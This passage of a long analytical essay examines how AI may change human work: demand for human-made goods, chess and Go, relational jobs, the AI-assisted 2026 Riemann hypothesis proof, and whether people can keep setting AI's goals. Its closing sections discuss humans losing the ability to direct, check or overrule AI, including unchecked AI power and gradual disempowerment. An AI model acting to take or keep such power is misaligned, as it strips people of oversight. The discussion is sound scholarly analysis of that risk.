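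Only some customers knew whether a person or an AI had designed each game. If people valued human design in itself, the AI's advantage should have been smaller among those who knew. The advantage was 6.8 cents among customers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Customers who were shown the labels had noticed them, since they later remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games.

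The experiment cannot rule out a modest preference for human design. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that knowing the designer could have been worth up to six or seven cents to human designers, about as much as the AI's whole advantage. The label also described only limited human involvement, since an AI had written the code for every game, and customers may have felt that none of the games was really human-made. In earlier experiments, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down art labelled as AI-made even when the AI had only helped a human artist.

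The market also did not test the preferences on which Imas relies most, because buyers were not getting the only copy of a game and did not know its designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between makers and buyers might have a larger effect than a label.

People's opinions of AI's work may also differ from what they pay for it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which people found a painting less beautiful and less valuable if they believed an AI had made it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compares 654 people's opinions of creative writing with what they would pay for it, and concludes that human authorship may matter less to readers than they think. Yet the bidders for Mandel's prints favoured human artists even though they were bidding real money. Perhaps people buy an art print partly for its connection to the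 artist, but buy a game mainly because it is fun.

### The audience for human chess and Go

Human chess has flourished even though engines are indisputably stronger than any human player and anyone with a phone can watch them play each other for free. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though many of those accounts are probably inactive. In 2024, Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for the world championship and a prize fund of $2.5 million.

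Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The company estimated that more than 200 million people watched. Professionals still compete for prizes in front of an audience, but Lee retired in 2019, saying that one reason was that AI could not be defeated. An audience may therefore keep valuing human play after a player has stopped finding it worthwhile. Lee seems to have felt much more strongly what the game designers felt when they saw the AI's work.

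These games show that a preference for human origin can survive for decades when the machine is both better and free. But they are unusually favourable cases. Spectators want to know which of two people will win, and they can't learn that by watching a machine play better moves. People who buy accounting software aren't following a contest between accountants, so they lack this reason to prefer a human. Competition organisers also search players for hidden devices, so the audience can be fairly confident that the moves are human.

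Large audiences do not create many jobs, either. Millions of people can watch the same two players, so most of the money goes to a few stars. In *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Imas calls performers and artists "red herrings" for this debate. He has in mind the relational jobs of nurses, teachers and baristas, who can look after only a few people at a time. His favourite example is the coffee chain Starbucks, which tried using more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas. However, its customers may have missed good service more than human company.

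### Restrepo's superhuman therapist

Restrepo claims that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. In defense, he asks whether you would still insist on seeing a human therapist if an AI could do everything the best therapists in the world can do, at any hour, and whether you would keep sick children away from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

The example of sick children is convincing because parents want a cure. Someone who sees a therapist to stop having panic attacks should probably choose whatever works best too. But a widower might visit a counsellor because he wants another person to know what his wife was like, and more compute would not give him that. In Restrepo's account, wages are limited by the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If enough customers feel as the widower does, that limit would not apply to the people who serve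 them.

It is hard to say how many customers would feel that way once the AI was much better. Relationships with family and friends seem the safest from replacement. They give people a relational role, but hardly anybody is paid for them.

Tastes may also change. Imas told Patel that people might come to see an AI therapist as the better product once they get used to the technology. He suggested that evolution could work against this, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution takes many generations, and tastes can change within one. A person could also be happy with an AI therapist and still want a human spouse.

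### Hidden and imitated origin

A preference for human work helps human workers only if buyers can tell which work is human, and often they can't. Chen and colleagues analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People also tended to assume that a human had made the pictures they liked. Among the 9,152 who named a favourite and judged its origin, 76.6% thought it was human-made, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. Whatever their view of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of respondents picked an AI-generated favourite and believed a person had made it. It is unclear whether believing a picture was human-made led people to like it, or the reverse.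 Either way, a seller who conceals a picture's origin could benefit from people's preference for human art.

Passing off machine-made goods as handmade could also drive honest makers out of business. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a handmade mug and $10 for a machine-made one, and a potter needs $25 to cover her costs. If half the mugs sold as handmade are fakes, a buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only $20, the average value. The potter then stops selling, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the price further.

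Reliable certificates would help, and Imas lists certifying where things come from among the jobs of the future. In-person services are much harder to fake, at least until robots can pass for human, so nurses and waiters are safer from this problem than illustrators or novelists.

### How many people such demand could employ

Imas says that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or roughly three in ten American workers. That figure includes everyone in those sectors, even hospital billing clerks and kitchen staff whom diners never see. But a job can become relational when machines take over its other tasks. Imas's example is a doctor whose only remaining task is to explain the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients will pay extra for that, the doctor still has a job, but a practice may need fewer doctors. Imas admits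 that nobody has collected the data needed to tell which jobs would survive this way.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks spending on people will probably become a negligible share of the economy. On the podcast with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting that once machines did most work, people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed tiny.

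Rich and poor households today choose from the same goods, so comparing them shows how extra money changes spending when there are no new products. AI would bring both extra money and new products, which is a serious problem for Imas's use of household data. Imas replies that craftsmen lost their customers when most people were still poor enough to need the cheaper product, and that demand for human work may return once everyone is rich. Both views fit the history reasonably well, and Trammell acknowledges that his prediction could be wrong.

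If relational work were the only paid work left and everybody spent all their income, labour's share of income would equal the share of spending that goes to relational work. If people spent 20% of their budgets on it, workers as a group would receive 20% of all income, compared with about 60% today. If the owners of AI reinvested half of their income in more machines, labour's share would drop to about 11%. Trammell expects the owners who save most to hold most of the wealth eventually, which would lower labour's share further.

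As in Restrepo's model, a small share of a much larger economy need not mean low pay. But workers have to get these jobs before they run out of money. Imas, who told Lichtenberg that "the speed of change really matters", still worries that AI could displace people faster than they can move into relational work.

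## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

The demand for human work that Imas describes does little to help research mathematicians, because a physicist who needs a theorem rarely cares who proved it. Universities hire and promote mathematicians largely for proving theorems, and AI overtook them at this in 2026. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case so far of experts losing their lead in the main work of their profession.

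On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the papers offered full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

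*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), written in early December, says that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, by the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026), uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to compare 2026 with earlier years. From 2015 to 2025, mathematicians solved about three famous problems a year, none with AI. In 2026 there were claimed solutions to 13, all found with AI.

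### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards (the π on the right is the ordinary number). There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The formula allows an error of up to 550.

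Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that in August the number theorist James Maynard, discussing a partial result that Claude had just improved, saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. He may have been right about those approaches, since the eventual proof built on a result that OpenAI released in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a complaint that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035.

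Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and by his account he chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One step involved a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

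OpenAI had obtained almost all of its October results from a simple prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out, whereas Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many attempts. Expert guidance therefore seems to have mattered for the hardest problem but been unnecessary for hundreds of others. It is hard to say how much it helped without knowing what Claude would have done alone. The history of centaur chess suggests that this kind of contribution can disappear within a few years.

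Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version out of Claude ran to over 250,000 pages, so he published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It came to about 17 million lines. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after checking four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
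2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks did not require anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the proof of the hypothesis last. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

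### Tao's five stages

Three months earlier, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) had described what would happen if AI became good at research. Tao started with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and revised it whenever he found a way to meet it without achieving what mathematicians want. This produced a five-stage process.

| Stage | What goes wrong without it | AI's part, according to Tao |
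|---|---|---|
| **Generating a proof** | The problem stays open | Already much faster in many cases |
| **Verifying it** | Wrong proofs pile up | Already much faster in many cases |
| **Explaining it** | Nobody understands the correct proofs | Mixed so far, likely to improve considerably |
| **Acceptance by other mathematicians** | Nobody builds on the result | Can filter submissions but not replace referees |
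| **Absorption into the standard theory** | Students never learn the result in its best form | Least suited to AI |

Tao thinks a proof can be too polished. When a person writes one up, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI can remove these traces, which makes the text easy to read but hard to learn from. As a student, Tao filled the margins of a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

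In the last stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable part of the process. He adds that AI depends on it, because the models learned from theories that people rebuilt over centuries.

Journals, prizes and hiring committees depend on proofs being scarce. Tao expects them to cope badly when proofs are abundant, because the stages after finding a proof will not speed up as much as finding it. Suppose the specialists in some field have time to absorb 100 new results a year. If AI raises the number of proofs from 100 to 1,000, the other 900 will go unabsorbed every year, even if checking gets faster. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. He also suggests that nobody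 should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The Riemann proof would probably have failed this test in November, since Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

It is less clear that the later stages will always need people. Acceptance by human mathematicians requires people by definition, but AI systems could build on a result that no human had accepted. Tao's view of the last stage is partly a prediction about what machines will be bad at. Today's AI learned from textbooks that people wrote, but people may not have to write future textbooks.

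### Whether an unread proof solves the problem

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has really solved such problems. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026), written after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about fluids, distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on to other experts and use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding much of why the theorem was true, so there was little need to separate the two.

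They argue that a solution must be both logical and intelligible. They accept that brilliant ideas without a complete proof can also hold a field back. But they say a logical proof that nobody understands provides only an answer, and they compare it to 42, the meaning of life according to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

De Toffoli and Duede add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof normally lets people check a theorem for themselves. Anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean certificate is trusting software and the people who ran it. That is true, but mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own fields, and the software is probably more reliable.

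The word "empty" is also too strong. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of them now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone has read the proof.

Still, mathematicians had mainly hoped that a proof would reveal new connections between branches of mathematics. Pagel points out that almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false, since computers had already confirmed the first 12 trillion cases. She thinks the connections are almost certainly somewhere in the 17 million lines, but nobody knows where, and she calls such results "un-useful truths".

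An unread solution might even slow a field down. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement about fluids, Tao (2026) said that the fluids problem had little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, and that its value lay largely in what people would learn by solving it. He worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, presumably because few people will spend years on a solved problem.

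Mathematicians are worse off than chess players in one respect. Two people can always play another game of chess or Go, but djbinder observes that a theorem stays proved. De Toffoli and Duede also reject the advice to "keep playing", which they consider an unnecessary retreat. They think mathematics was never just about solving problems, so AI cannot have beaten people at it by solving them.

### If people are needed because AI explains badly

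People who say that mathematics still needs human understanding may mean that AI explains its results badly, or that human understanding is the purpose of mathematics. Better AI would undermine only the first claim.

Good evidence from 2026 supports that claim. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known, and criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. A more careful company could have avoided some of these problems with the same model. But Tao found that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and cover the interesting ones too briefly.

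Yet Tao cites a test in which AI did fairly well. Experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and clarity. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The models dated from May 2026 or earlier.

People also began using AI to explain the Riemann proof almost immediately. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines, by McBurnett's count. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright, so much of the hardest explaining remained. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas (Torres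 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

AI also helped with refereeing. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same result, written without AI, appeared online. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Referees working by hand would probably have needed months.

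AI's weakness at explaining therefore gives mathematicians important work for now. But AI companies can work on this weakness, and it would be surprising if it lasted much longer than AI's weakness at proving theorems did.

### If understanding is the purpose

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. One can turn this into an argument that does not depend on what machines can do:

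1. The purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it.
2. Nobody can understand something on another person's behalf.
3. So mathematics cannot achieve its purpose without people, however capable AI becomes.

The second premise is hard to deny. A friend can explain a joke to you but cannot find it funny for you.

The first premise is more doubtful. Tao lists several goals of mathematics, including solving applied problems, and an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand may be happy with an answer alone. It also looks rather convenient for mathematicians to say that theorems were never the point just as machines have become better at proving them, though the view predates 2026. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that success meant enabling people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

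The profession has not always acted on Thurston's view. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, says that Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing a guide to modern mathematics. Gowers felt free to do so because he already had a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says he never wrote down what he considers his best theorem. He had already left academia for a start-up, and mentioned the result only in a remark on the last slide of a talk.

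Understanding seems to be one purpose of mathematics among several, and probably the main one in its purest branches. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) says that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures in number theory, would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. People would still have a great deal to understand.

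AI might come to understand mathematics too. The mathematician Michael Harris notes in Boston Review that philosophers cannot agree on what mathematical understanding is. If it is the ability to carry out reasoning successfully, as one of them suggests, then Claude presumably had some when it finished the Riemann proof. This does not affect the argument about human understanding, since a person who wants to know why the primes behave as they do does not find out merely because an AI has learned it.

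### What people would do if AI also taught

If AI also explained its proofs beautifully, taught every student patiently and picked the most rewarding questions to work on, people would still have a place in mathematics under the argument from purpose, but only as learners.

Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, hopes that mathematicians will earn credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody might have thought of an idea. Such an explanation often starts with a simple but wrong approach, finds where it fails and repairs it. He says there will never be an equivalent of Lean for this work, because no computer can certify that an explanation is good. That may make such work harder to automate. But an AI company can ask thousands of readers whether they followed an explanation and train its model on their answers, so people could well lose their lead at explaining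 too.

AI could also choose questions by predicting which answers would teach people most. A person might still prefer a different question out of curiosity, and that would be no more a mistake than reading one novel instead of another. The choice would matter to that person, but mathematics would no longer depend on it.

Some mathematicians would enjoy this life. McBurnett quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who spoke on his hundredth birthday of the pleasure of "watching mathematics move forward". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to very different problems. He was "stunned", and he could appreciate what the AI had done with the trick because he had spent years working on it.

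Others may find it much harder. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand new ideas but took much longer than the best students. Almost all of them gave up on research. Sahai thinks every mathematician is about to learn how it feels not to keep up. His example is a little discouraging, because being able to understand mathematics was not enough to keep those students in it. They might have stayed if the profession had cared less about speed.

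### Paying people to understand

Even if human understanding is the purpose of mathematics, that does not mean anyone should be paid for it. A government that wanted more people to understand mathematics could fund free AI tutors for everyone instead of professors' salaries.

Yates compares mathematics with art, which has value even though many people do not appreciate it. He retells a story in which a student asked Euclid what he would gain from geometry. Euclid had a servant give the student three coins and then threw him out. His point was that a real student would not need the coins, so the story illustrates why mathematics is worth learning but offers little to anyone hoping to earn a salary from it.

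Mathematicians have a stronger claim to public money if their understanding benefits other people. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) defends keeping human understanding central partly on practical grounds. If the relevant experts understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, it argues, they would find new uses for them. But Aaronson makes an exception for anyone who is happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. If AI became better than people at both, this argument would no longer support paying people to do them.

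Mathematicians can also benefit the public without being better than AI, by independently checking its results. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, describes a "dark age" in which scientific output soars while independent human science declines. The public would then have to trust AI companies about what their systems had discovered and whether it answered the right question. Even the check of the Riemann proof relied on people who knew what the hypothesis was supposed to say. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, similarly wants human understanding to help keep the applications of mathematics in line with what the world needs.

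A society could reasonably pay for independent experts for the same reason shareholders pay for auditors, who need not be better at business than the managers they check. This would justify keeping some mathematicians, along with the teachers and students needed to replace them. It probably would not justify keeping as many as universities employ now, unless students also keep preferring human teachers.

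Young people have to decide whether to pursue mathematics before any of this is settled. *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) includes a letter from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and was now "at an utter loss". Lozano-Robledo's advice is to keep calm and carry on studying mathematics. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) thinks established mathematicians have a responsibility to protect young researchers' ideas and recognise their contributions.

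The mathematician Pavel Etingof, who also consults for Anthropic, and the historian Slava Gerovitch expect theorems to lose their value as a currency, as gold would if strangers could make it from other metals. McBurnett quotes their hope that teaching and explaining will earn recognition instead. That would help while good explanations are scarce. If AI makes them plentiful too, they will lose their value in the same way, and academic careers will depend on how many posts the public is willing to fund for other reasons.

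## Whether humans can go on setting the goals

The public can set goals for mathematicians, for example by deciding how many to fund, without being good at mathematics. Many people who expect AI to outdo them at everything still expect to keep setting goals in this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes OpenAI's view that one of people's main jobs in the long run will be "deciding what is worth doing".

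The usual argument for humans continuing to set the goals is that being better at achieving goals does not give AI the right to choose them, just as a builder's skill does not entitle him to decide what kitchen a couple should have. People have defended this principle by arguing that only they can say what they want, that expertise does not give anyone a right to rule, or that ethical judgement requires feelings no machine can have.

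Even if one of these defences succeeds, it shows only that people ought to set the goals. They might still be unable to, because they don't understand the options, can't tell whether AI has done what they asked, or have no power to insist.

### The last human job

In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar of King's College London argue that AI will eventually take every job, and that "human feedback provider" will be the last. They imagine an AI that works out how much salt to put in each mouthful of a meal to make a particular person as healthy and happy as possible. The AI would have to experiment on that person, perhaps in simulated realities, and learn from their reactions.

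Tuncdogan and Acar accept that this job will end too, once a computer understands people completely. For most purposes it could end much sooner, because an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do, much as someone who has been married for thirty years can usually order for their spouse in a restaurant. The person eating the salted meal also directs little. Like a volunteer in a drug trial, they supply essential data but don't decide what the trial is for.

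The argument works better if telling an AI what we want is a decision and not just information. Predicting an election perfectly does not put anybody in office, just as predicting perfectly that a woman will accept a marriage proposal does not make her engaged. If giving instructions is like voting or accepting a proposal, people can keep the role of setting goals even when AI knows exactly what they will say. But the role then depends on their right to decide, which Tuncdogan and Acar do not defend.

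### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund defends something close to it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), a book about why experts should not rule over voters. He breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims:

1. Some political decisions really are better than others.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Their knowledge gives them the right to rule.

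Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but rejects the third. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should be in charge because they are right. A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take away your cigarettes. Estlund thinks nobody may rule others without a justification that would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably doubt any proposed group of experts, partly because its members may share biases that nobody has identified.

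This reasoning applies to AI experts as well as human ones. An AI that knew which tax policy would make a country happiest could give excellent advice, but it would have no right to impose the policy. Hidden biases may be an even greater worry with AI, since millions of copies of one model would share whatever biases its training had produced.

However, if an AI had given better advice than parliament for fifty years, on questions whose answers people could check afterwards, distrusting it might become unreasonable. Estlund also allows that authority doesn't always need actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger has to obey, because it would be wrong to refuse. An AI that alone knew how to stop a pandemic might have a similar claim to authority while the emergency lasted.

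People could also give away the role of setting goals. A couple can tell their builder to do whatever he thinks best, and an electorate could say the same to an AI. As long as the voters can reverse that decision, they still have the final say, though they may rarely use it. If they can't, even a well-meaning AI would have unchecked power over them.

Estlund's argument shows that being more intelligent would not give AI a right to rule over people, but it doesn't show that people have a right to rule over AI. If AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, people would need some other reason for setting those systems' goals.

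### Stewart's argument from the nervous system

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, offers a reason that would apply however intelligent AI became:

1. Whoever leads society needs an ethical system that will last.
2. Only a being that feels the consequences of its actions can have one.
3. Feeling them requires a central nervous system in a living body.
4. Nobody can build or simulate a central nervous system, because it has to grow.
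5. So AI will never be qualified to lead.

Stewart argues that ethics requires feeling. He compares AI to a psychopath, who can imitate empathy well enough to win someone's trust and then exploit them without regret. He thinks an AI that displayed empathy without feeling it could abandon its ethics "in a single processing cycle" if a calculation favoured doing so.

This danger is real, but it comes as much from a psychopath's selfish goals as from the missing feelings. Someone who felt very little but always kept their promises would be safe to deal with. Having feelings doesn't make people reliable, as Stewart partly concedes when he writes that people are envious, selfish and quick to anger. A more serious difference is how quickly software can change, but engineers might be able to make it stable without giving it feelings.

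Stewart writes that erasing a conscious AI might be a great loss but would not be immoral, because the AI could not truly understand death. He defines consciousness as self-awareness and the ability to take charge of one's existence. By that definition, a conscious machine could in principle feel nothing, but it doesn't follow that every conscious machine would feel nothing. If one pleaded for its life, its lack of nerves would be weak evidence that erasing it did no harm.

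The claim that nobody can build a nervous system rests mainly on the system's complexity. Stewart quotes an estimate that one side of a single synapse, a junction between nerve cells, contains about 1,000 distinct proteins, and that analysing their possible interactions would take 2,000 years. He adds that a computer the size of the solar system would probably take several hundred million years to duplicate the development of human ethics.

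An engineer may not need to copy a body protein by protein or rerun evolution, the two tasks that these figures make look hopeless. A cochlear implant lets deaf people hear without copying the cells of the inner ear. A baby develops in nine months because its DNA already contains the result of three billion years of evolution, and reproducing that result would not require repeating the process. Stewart himself says that a nervous system can be grown, so his argument doesn't rule out an AI connected to nerve tissue grown in a laboratory.

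Stewart's argument also depends on the inference that Estlund rejects. It concludes that people should lead because they understand right and wrong better than AI. If that inference were valid, the most compassionate people would have a right to rule everyone else, and AI would have a right to rule people as soon as it understood ethics better than they did. Estlund's argument is a safer basis for the directing role because it doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything.

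### Ants giving instructions

People who have every right to set the goals may still be unable to set sensible ones. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human has thought of, so no human can give an example of one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by supposing that ants had somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. He assumes that the humans obey, and describes in seven imaginary memoirs how badly things could still turn out.

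| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and an epidemic destroys the colonies |
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of saving ants from anteaters | They farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them |
| Study the world, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
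| Study the world, but only pass on information | They cannot explain infection to an ant |
| Use what they learn, but only through actions that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves the anthill as it is | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A council of humans disagrees about what that is, then sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

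To get most of what the humans could do for them, the ants would have to give broad instructions, which leave the important decisions to the humans. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms, for example, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want from space travel, since an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature.

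The analogy exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. Unlike ants, people can ask questions and reflect on what they want. They can also judge many results without understanding the methods behind them. A town council that knows no hydraulics can still say that the high street must not flood, and check next winter whether it did. Judging by results works less well when the damage is hard to trace. Ants living near an anteater farm might notice more anteaters but would not know that their protectors were responsible.

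Conitzer also considers whether AI might surpass people only modestly, so that a talented person could follow its reasoning after a lifetime of study. He is sceptical, noting that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. But people may need less understanding to direct a technology than Conitzer suggests. Engineers have used quantum physics to build lasers, and a hospital can decide whether to buy one even if no physicist has a good intuition for the underlying physics.

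He discusses another possibility that would support Tuncdogan and Acar's view. An AI might be far more intelligent than people but have no experience of its own, like a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. People could then tell it what it is like to be human, which it could not work out for itself. That would help most with choices between things people have already experienced, because nobody can report what an unfamiliar kind of life feels like before living it.

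If people can't give good instructions, they might leave the AI to find out what is right. Conitzer thinks this would be more reassuring if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong for the AI to discover. But he asks whether we would accept the answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards. Anyone who would refuse wants people to keep some authority over the goals, even if the AI is right about what is good.

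### A model of collapsing skill

People also need some skill to notice when an AI has not done what they asked. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask what happens to skills as people hand more work to AI. *H* is human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate. Skill changes at the rate

*dH*/*dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

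The part before the minus sign is learning, and the part after it is forgetting. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on. Park and colleagues set ε, a small allowance for learning from scratch, at 0.01. Forgetting speeds up as people delegate more, and β sets how quickly a particular skill fades.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. This can create a vicious circle in which people who delegate practise less, lose skill, and then delegate more because the AI looks better by comparison.

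Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, and repeated the simulation 50 times for each level of AI ability. Average skill fell most steeply when *K* was around 0.85:

| AI ability (*K*) | Human skill at the end (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

On this scale, an AI with a score of 1 matches human experts on a set of professional exams and other tests. Park and colleagues put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and a successor, GPT-4.1, at 0.96 two years later. If the model is right, AI passed the threshold years ago and the loss of skill has already begun. But the researchers admit that such tests may overstate how well AI does real work.

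Compulsory practice helps in the simulation, but less than the paper's headline figure suggests. When *K* is 0.9, making people do a fifth of their work without AI raises their final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. That is still far below 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. To reach 0.5, people must work without AI for about two days in every five.

There is reasonable evidence that people lose skills they stop using. Park and colleagues cite a study in which specialists used AI for 12 weeks to find precancerous growths in the bowel, and then found them 21% less often without it. In another study, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower in an exam without it, but those whose AI gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss.

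The evidence for a sudden collapse is much weaker. Park and colleagues fitted their learning equation to school mathematics results from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation fitted well, but that does not show that the internet caused the changes, and it provides little evidence about a collapse that has not happened. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

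The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that learning requires existing skill. This may be realistic for a society that has lost its teachers, but every child who learns to read starts out unable to. Schools and apprenticeships could therefore prevent much of the damage, as Park and colleagues recognise.

The model also measures skill at doing tasks, which differs from skill at choosing goals. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at finding their way, but they still know where they want to go. The danger is that they won't notice when the system takes them somewhere else. Once *K* reaches 1, the model no longer has a stable state in which people keep their full skill, though the exact threshold hardly matters for AI that surpasses people in every domain.

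### Losing power gradually

People might know what they want and be able to check whether they are getting it, yet have no way to insist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

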